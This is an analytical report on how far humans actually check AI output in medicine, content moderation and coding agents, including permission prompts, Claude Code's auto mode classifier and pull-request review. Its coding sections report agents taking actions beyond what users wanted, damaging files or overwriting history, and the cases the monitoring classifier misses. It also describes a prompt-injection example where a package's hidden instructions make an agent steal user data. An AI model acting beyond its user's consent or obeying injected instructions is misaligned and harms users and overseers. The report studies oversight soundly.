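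It is less clear how many drafts clinicians send unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that in live pilots, clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it. But in the laboratory study of patient messages, more than a third of doctors sent flawed drafts unedited. Those doctors received a draft for every message, whereas doctors at work can discard drafts they dislike, so the ones they keep are better on average.

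The Dutch hospital prevented drafts from being sent with one click. This ensures that a doctor opens the reply, but not that the doctor checks it against the patient's record. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the pattern of edits suggests safe use, but they measured similarity between texts and did not check the replies patients received for errors.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that a doctor found errors in 57 of 100 drafts from Stanford. The error rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers had filled half of the sample with drafts that an automated checker had flagged. The doctor checked only the drafts, although the records also held the replies that clinicians finally sent.

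### Notes that doctors sign

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, produced 7,545 notes this way. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. Doctors left 14.9 percent of these unchanged, and the median share of words changed across all 960 was 9 percent. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

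The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented content in 11.5 percent and, in 5.3 percent, an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. At the 5.3 percent rate, the whole pilot would have produced about 400 drafts with a serious error. If doctors had left 14.9 percent of those untouched as well, about 60 would have entered patients' records unchanged. The real number could be lower, because doctors are more likely to edit a draft when they spot a serious error, or higher, because they may edit a draft and leave the error in. The 5.3 percent also leaves out any error the doctors overlooked, since they were rating drafts of their own notes.

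Much larger records from the University of California, Irvine, suggest that most clinicians there do edit the AI drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft sections with the final versions. Of the 207 clinicians with enough sections to classify, four made no changes at all, and 175 left about 5.5 percent of their sections unchanged. The study counted medical and everyday terms, so it would not detect a corrected dose.

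In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) coded 713 edits in 200 of the Irvine notes by subject. Forty percent concerned tests, procedures or other orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medicines and 26 percent diagnoses, and some edits fell into several categories. Far fewer concerned wording or tone. The researchers sampled only notes that someone had edited, so the percentages describe only reviewers who made changes.

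Clinicians also adjusted how certain the notes sounded. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, found 3,440 sections in which the replacement text was less certain and 2,516 in which it was more certain. Most often, clinicians replaced "likely" with "possibly". Someone skimming for typing errors would be unlikely to make that change, so it is some of the best evidence in these records that doctors read for meaning. However, about 90 percent of sections had no replacement that changed the level of certainty.

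Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). The clinicians said they edited drafts to correct errors, but also to satisfy billing rules and protect themselves from lawsuits. Some of the errors they described were serious, such as a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Most of the clinicians were frequent users of the tool, who may know its weaknesses better than others do.

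Doctors may also add to a draft without questioning what it already contains. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. This could mean that the drafts were accurate but incomplete, or that doctors never checked the existing sentences.

Telling these apart requires auditing the signed notes, and there is much less evidence from such audits. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That is a large improvement, but speech recognition often garbles words visibly, while a scribe built on a language model can invent a fluent and plausible sentence.

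*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small study, compared how doctors check AI drafts with what they write unaided. One of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed this, and the least experienced left it in. Six other drafts omitted something, but when the same doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58 percent of the time. An audit that counted every omission as a failure of review would therefore have attributed to the AI gaps that doctors also leave in their own notes.

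Few of these records show how long doctors spend checking a note. In simulations cited by *For the record*, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) found that emergency clinicians spent 57 seconds less per patient in the electronic record when they used an AI scribe. They may have typed less, checked less or both, but it is impossible to tell which from the total time.

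### Mammograms sorted by risk

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women shows that AI can improve results while radiologists still read every scan. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read those with the highest scores.

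Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44 percent fewer readings. Since every scan still had at least one reader, about 12 percent must have had two.

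Several features of this design probably helped ensure that radiologists actually examined the scans. The software determined how many radiologists read each scan, but did not clear any scan by itself. A radiologist still had to look at the image and decide whether to call the woman back, because the score was not a decision they could simply approve. Radiologists recalled only about 2 percent of women, so they must have chosen not to recall most of those whose scans had the highest scores. Sorting also concentrated the cancers in the group with two readers, and people are more willing to report a target when targets are more common. With fewer scans to read, radiologists could also spend longer on the difficult ones, although the trial does not establish that they did.

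The trial compared two whole arrangements, so it cannot show which of these features mattered. The higher detection rate also does not show how well radiologists caught the software's mistakes. In the small British experiment with mammograms, readers were less likely to find a cancer that the AI had failed to mark than they were without AI. The same could have happened in Sweden, and overall detection would still have risen if the software helped radiologists find enough other cancers.

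### Endoscopists without their AI

A doctor who does better with AI may still become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, but their doctors still performed some procedures without it. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

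Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. It also measured how well doctors find growths without the software, which is a different task from judging its suggestions. But doctors need that ability to notice growths the software misses.

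The Polish doctors may have lost some skill, or the habit of searching the whole image without a prompt. A lack of incentive does not easily explain the decline, because they had no software to rely on during these procedures and had strong reason to search carefully. Three months of data cannot show whether the skill or the habit would return with practice.

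## Content moderation: what reports and appeals show

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires the largest social media platforms to report how much of their moderation they automate, how accurate their software is and how many moderators they have. It also gives users a right to appeal, which creates a record of how often a second review changes the decision.

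### The path of a post

When a user uploads a post, a classifier (software that estimates how likely the post is to break a rule) typically scores it. If the score is high enough, the software removes the post by itself. Human moderators get posts flagged by an algorithm or by users, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Moderators can remove a post, restrict it or leave it up. Most other posts stay online without any moderator seeing them.

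A platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a copy to a public database. The user can appeal to the platform and can also take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

Platforms claim that people make decisions mainly at two points, the moderation queue and the internal appeal. The DSA forbids platforms to decide appeals by automated means alone. Some platforms claim human decisions at a third point as well. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports Snapchat's statement that people review all reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. A moderator working through a queue is usually in the loop, because the post stays up until they act. When software removes a post, a person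 is at most on the loop, and may never look at the post unless the user objects.

### How much software decides alone

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Its automated systems handled 93.8 percent of the violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million pieces, 94.1 percent of them automatically. Earlier totals are not comparable because the 2025 figure included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

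TikTok has also cut its moderation staff. Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that the company had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or 41 percent fewer, according to Social Media Today. The DSA allows such cuts. It requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently but sets no specific rules on moderation resources, as Virkkunen (2025) explained in an answer to the European Parliament on behalf of the Commission.

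The 6.2 percent of removals that involved a person amount to about 7 million in six months, or about 15 per working day for each of roughly 3,700 moderators. Yet in *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), TikTok workers in London said their target was once 1,000 videos a day. If moderators for the EU have anything like that workload, they leave up nearly every post they review, and a count of removals doesn't include those decisions.

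Platforms must also publish three measures of how well their software performs. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right. Precision is the share of the posts it acted on that really broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the second half of 2025, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
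|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's software was right about almost 99 percent of posts but caught almost none of those that broke the rules, unless the figure for recall (the share of rule-breaking posts caught) is a reporting mistake. Both figures can be true because so few posts break a rule that software that never removed anything would also be right about nearly all posts.

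TikTok's recall equals the share of violating content that its software handled without human review. This suggests that TikTok counted a violation as missed only if its staff later dealt with it, and left out violations that nobody found. Its accuracy is also close to the figure of about 91.7 percent that results from excluding every post the software rightly left alone. Facebook's 100 percent presumably includes such posts, so the two platforms seem to be measuring different things.

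The precision figure implies that TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million pieces of content in the EU in six months. The real number could be higher, depending on how TikTok decided which removals were correct. In its first report under the DSA, TikTok (2023) considered the outcomes of user appeals "the relevant measure" of its automated removals. If it still used that measure in 2025, it would have counted wrong removals as correct when nobody appealed them.

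### What the database labels record

The public DSA Transparency Database has one field for whether software detected the post and another for whether the platform's decision was "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated". "Partially automated" covers both a moderator who studies a post for five minutes after software has suggested which rule applies and one who clicks "confirm" without looking. It could also cover a single human decision that software then applies to thousands of copies. No label shows whether the moderator opened the post, how long they took or whether they disagreed with the software, so even "not automated" records only nominal review.

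In March 2026 the European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* that a new common template would let people check the database against platforms' own reports. Trujillo and colleagues made that comparison in May, using 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms.

TikTok marked 91 percent of its statements as fully automated, which was broadly consistent with its report. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked 99 percent as partially automated but reported that software alone made a very large share of its decisions. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated even though almost every one concerned a post from the same day, a combination the researchers call implausible.

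The platforms' reports and the database differed even in the number of decisions. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' posts for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. For LinkedIn, the figures were 4 million and 150,000. Facebook's two totals were within about 7 percent of each other. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the two kinds of reporting and that platforms interpret the labels differently, and they ask the Commission for stricter definitions. Until it provides them, nobody can use the labels to work out how many of Facebook's or X's decisions a person made.

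### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals to independent bodies succeed more often. From April 2025 to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the 2,907 cases in which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report*.

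It would be wrong to conclude that platforms get 30 or 59 percent of their decisions wrong, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Imagine four platforms that each remove a million posts, receive 20,000 appeals and reverse 6,000 of those removals, always correctly. All four have a reversal rate of 30 percent, but their error rates can be very different:

| Removals that were wrong | Wrong removals that users appeal | Correct removals that users appeal |
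|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where users are equally likely to appeal mistaken and correct removals. The top row fits a platform where users mostly appeal when they have a good case, and the bottom row fits one where spammers appeal every removal and ordinary users give up.

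TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements therefore equaled 4.8 percent of removals. If the reinstatements were correct and all involved videos removed that quarter, at least 4.8 percent of the removals were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because this figure leaves out wrongly removed videos that TikTok never reinstated.

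Selection affects the outside appeals even more. About half of the cases Appeals Centre Europe reviewed concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The Centre overturned 70 percent of those decisions, but only 31 percent of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that campaign against hatred or work on online safety and media. These organisations can pick posts that clearly break the rules, and 68 percent of their cases succeeded. The 59 percent would change if different people complained, even if the platforms moderated as before.

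A platform could avoid this problem by drawing 1,000 removals at random and having another moderator judge each one, ideally without knowing the original decision. If 20 were wrong, the error rate would be about 2 percent, with a margin of about one percentage point. That result would rule out the other three rows of the table. A random sample of posts left up would show what the platform misses, but it would have to be much larger because few posts break a rule. Unlike appeals, separate samples of decisions by people and by software would show which are right more often.

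### Outside review without the post

In most of its cases, Appeals Centre Europe never saw the content in dispute. If a platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these in the year to March 2026, 72 percent of all its decisions. Counting them as reversals would raise the share of decisions in users' favour to 88 percent, but in those cases nobody at the Centre had examined whether the platform was right.

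The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and could review fewer than 150. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, although the user had provided all the agreed identifying details.

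Platforms also don't have to act on a default decision. Even when the Centre reviewed the content, they often ignored the result. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knew of only a handful that they had carried out. Outside appeal was often nominal review, because the reviewer either had no evidence to examine or could not change the outcome. Platforms' internal appeals may also have problems. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

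### About 20 seconds a post

Moderators describe having very little time for each post. Gebrekidan's 11 interviewees in London said TikTok changed their target from 1,000 videos a day to 172 an hour, which leaves 21 seconds for each. They also had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed. At that speed, 21 seconds is enough for 42 seconds of footage, with no time left to think or look up a rule, so nobody could have met both requirements unless the videos were much shorter than that on average.

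Two American lawsuits allege that TikTok allowed moderators at most 25 seconds per video. The moderator Candie Frazier made this claim in December 2021 and also alleged that moderators watched three to ten videos at once, the South China Morning Post reported. Two other moderators made the same claim in a suit a few months later and added that TikTok expected more than 80 percent accuracy, according to WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022). TikTok declined to comment on the later suit.

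Moderators in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of research by the labour rights group Equidem. At 12 seconds each, 1,000 cases would take less than three and a half hours, so these figures don't fit a full shift of continuous review.

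A study of moderators in India by Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, offers the best evidence of how time pressure affects decisions. The moderators had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each, the University of Queensland reports. Chatterjee watched through screen sharing as they chose items they could assess quickly and left complex ones waiting. On some platforms it took two steps to remove a post and four to make it less visible, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words because this was faster than making their own assessment, so moderators who follow the software may not trust it.

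Pay can add to the pressure. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, based on a survey of 206 moderators and more than 40 interviews, reports that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of some moderators' pay. One moderator in Tunisia said daily video targets had more than doubled in a year. UNI campaigns for lower quotas, and a British union supported Gebrekidan's study, so both unions had an interest in the results. But the Indian study found similar handling times.

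In response to moderators' complaints about their conditions, Telus, a contractor that has moderated content for Meta, estimated that distressing material makes up less than 5 percent of what they review. Both companies said that employees' well-being was a top priority, according to Oman Observer's *Big Tech moderators unite to fight trauma*. These replies concern moderators' health, not whether they have enough time to judge a post correctly.

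Employers check the quality of moderators' decisions. In London, quality analysts settled disagreements over posts, and a worker who scored below 90 percent three times in a row could be put on a performance plan and lose their job. Michał Szmagaj, a former moderator for Meta, said in UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* that colleagues cried before work because they feared losing their contract or bonus over an audit.

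Such a score measures whether the moderator agrees with the analyst, who can also be wrong. It may also fail to detect a moderator who has stopped looking at the posts. If 5 percent of the posts in a queue break a rule, a moderator who approves every post without looking will score about 95 percent on a random check and meet a 90 percent target.

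## Logs of coding agents and code review

People can check a coding agent's work at two points. While the agent is working, it may show a permission prompt and wait for its user to approve a command or a file edit. When it has finished, the agent or its user can submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's shared code. Other developers can then comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it, and someone with the authority merges it. A pull request can wait until someone has time to read it, but a bad command can delete a database seconds after the user approves it.

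Both checks leave records of real work on a larger scale than any experiment can match. The companies that sell the agents own the prompt logs, so outsiders see only the totals those companies publish. Researchers can study pull requests in the public records of open-source projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

### Fewer prompts, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), but users could turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions.

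Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. A turn runs from a user's instruction to the point where the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. In its view, newcomers approve each step (human "in the loop") and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (human "on the loop"). The trends could also mean that many users have largely stopped checking. The Decoder, a news site, covered the same data and stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

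Users who interrupt more often are not necessarily paying more attention. A user who answers prompts can stop an unwanted command by rejecting it, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. So even if people objected as often as before, some of their objections would be counted as interruptions instead of rejections. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 percent of turns. Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions themselves.

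The comparison by experience also involves different people. It covers only users who signed up since 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

Fewer interventions can also mean that fewer are needed. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

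How well a user can monitor an agent depends partly on how long it runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away could still read the result soon after. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and few people will watch a screen for that long. On complex tasks the agent stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, but this helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

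Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. "Involved" can mean only that the action required approval, so these figures describe nominal review. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible.

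Anthropic does not report how often users stopped the agent when it was about to do something harmful, which is the figure needed to decide between the two readings.

### What users approve in advance

Users can write rules that let certain commands through, instead of answering every prompt or turning them all off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can put almost any operation into a Python script. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all active users wrote one that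 broad.

At some point, 62 percent of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In these cases, the human check described in the product's default settings happened once, in advance, or not at all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had damaged files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31, the prompt had told the user too little. A few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format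 it found in wide use. Because people don't report uneventful sessions, the 80 cases cannot show how risky automatic approval is. The 31 cases show that answering prompts doesn't protect users from effects the prompts don't mention.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's August 2026 announcement. The announcement suggests that a rate this high means many users approve prompts by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. These explanations may be right, but a high approval rate is very weak evidence for them.

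Let *e* be the base error rate (here, the share of commands that a user ought to reject), *f* the false-rejection rate and *h* the detection rate. Users approve most of the good commands and some of the bad ones:

approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *h*)

Suppose 0.5 percent of commands are bad and users reject 2.5 percent of good ones. If they catch 14 percent of the bad commands, roughly the share that Anthropic's paid testers caught, they approve 97.4 percent of all prompts. If they catch 90 percent, they approve 97.1 percent. The difference is less than 0.4 percentage points because the detection rate affects only the 0.5 percent of commands that are bad. Yet the number of bad commands that go ahead in every 10,000 prompts falls from 43 to five.

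The next table shows four groups of users who each approve exactly 9,700 of 10,000 prompts.

| Bad commands | Share of bad commands caught | Share of good commands rejected | Bad commands approved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 14% | 2.9% | 43 |
| 50 | 90% | 2.6% | 5 |
| 300 | 14% | 2.7% | 258 |
| 300 | 90% | 0.3% | 30 |

Anthropic has enough prompts to measure a 0.4-point difference precisely, but the same difference would appear if users became slightly more or less fussy about harmless commands.

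A change in the approval rate over time is just as ambiguous. If the agent improved and its share of bad commands fell from 5 to 0.5 percent, careful users who always catch 90 percent of bad commands would go from approving 93 percent of all commands to approving 97 percent. The rise would be nearly the same with no improvement in the agent if careless users, who always catch 14 percent of bad commands, went from rejecting 7 percent of good commands to rejecting 3 percent. Allow-rules also complicate the comparison because they change which commands produce a prompt.

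An approval rate becomes informative when errors are common. If 10 percent of commands were bad, users who approved 97 percent of prompts would catch at most 30 percent of the bad ones. The rate is least useful for the rare, serious errors that permission prompts are meant to stop.

Users behave differently when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, when changing course is easy. Users may also reject a sound plan because it made them think of a better one. The 39 percent rejection rate makes it unlikely that users approve whatever the agent shows them, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they would catch later.

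For comparison, OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives. Fatigue can't be the reason for that rate, because software does not get tired of prompts.

### Automated checking by default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI had already introduced a similar option for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this option as using a separate agent to approve or deny certain actions. In that mode, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. In its documentation, OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the coding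 agent still needs approval for the same actions and only the reviewer has changed.

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. Developers can inspect and undo the edits later. Shell commands and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is fast and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the blocked actions and allows most of the harmless ones. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

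The main evidence for the change is the test in which the automated check caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, checking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The grading identified such harm in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

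This second comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode and may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if harm were equally common in both modes.

The earlier engineering post gives the false-rejection rate that the August announcement left out. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. These rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 3.6, compared with the rough estimate of 0.8 for the paid testers. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. An employee had refused each of these actions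 or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If the actions that nobody noticed are harder to spot, the classifier probably misses more of them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Yan cites an independent benchmark that points to the same weakness. Automated permission systems missed some actions beyond the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A user who reads the permission prompt has an advantage over these systems because they know what they meant.

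The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated checking is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but objects to relying on it. Automated checking still missed 11 percent of the commands in Anthropic's test. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In his example, a software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

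Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, and only 0.09 percent succeeded against its newest models with the permission checks switched off. So nearly all the protection in that test came from the models, not from auto mode's new check.

Whether the new default improves safety depends on what each user did before. For someone who had turned off the prompts or clicked through them, the classifier adds a safeguard. For someone who read every command, Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that it is "arguably a regression". The planted-error test suggests that the first group is far larger, although its testers had no projects of their own to protect.

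The change also moves work to the second check. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produced about 25 percent more pull requests, and some companies now let agents run overnight and have people review the finished changes in the morning. Even before this, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that the volume of AI-produced code was outgrowing people's capacity to check it thoroughly.

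### Who reviews an agent's pull requests

Some open-source projects require human involvement in AI-assisted changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) on GitHub. The survey found AI policies in 118 repositories. Of those policies, 74 percent required human involvement, so fewer than one in ten of the repositories surveyed had such a requirement.

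Recorded human review is also fairly uncommon. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had comments only from AI tools, and about 16 percent had a human take part in the review.

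These figures do not show that reviewers neglect agents' work in particular. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that a human took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' changes and 30.8 percent of the people's. In the remaining repositories, the same counts imply a human share of only about 10 percent. The low overall figure therefore comes largely from projects outside the comparison, where people may review little of anybody's code. The count also combines changes that projects merged with those they rejected or left open, and a change that nobody wants does not need careful review.

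People may take part equally often in reviews of agents' and people's pull requests but do different things in them. On agents' pull requests, 26 percent of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6 percent on people's pull requests. Excluding these and other automated commands, humans left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human pull request. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so not all of them are criticism. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents' pull requests may have needed less discussion.

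Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion with AI-generated code than with code written by people.

### The same data, opposite conclusions

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the answer can depend on how one counts. They collected pull requests from 2,860 repositories up to February 2026 and examined who took part in reviewing the merged ones. The table shows the average across projects.

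| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who had invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is a tool, the person who invoked it is the author and cannot review the change independently. Counted this way, 25 percent of agents' changes had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48 percent of people's changes. If the agent is the author, a review by the person who invoked it counts as independent, and the share for agents' changes rises to about 65 percent.

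Both ways of counting are defensible, and the better one depends on what the review is for. The person who invoked the agent did not write the code, so they may notice mistakes that an author rereading their own work would miss. But they chose the task, want it finished and may have misunderstood the problem, so an outside reviewer is more useful for catching a misguided change.

The share of agents' merged changes that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14 percent for people's changes. The 61 percent that Duma and colleagues found comes from a dataset that other researchers date to the first seven months of 2025, so it probably overstates how much goes unreviewed now. The median wait before agents' changes were merged rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026,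 compared with about eight hours for people's changes.

How often projects merge agents' work without review seems to depend on the type of change. They skipped review for 69 percent of changes to tests, 41 percent of code reorganisations and 25 percent of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects judge which changes are risky. This would be a sensible use of limited time, although a faulty test can hide a serious bug later.

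### Do reviewers become more lenient?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers instead of projects. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the share requesting changes halved. Reviewers also left 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code.

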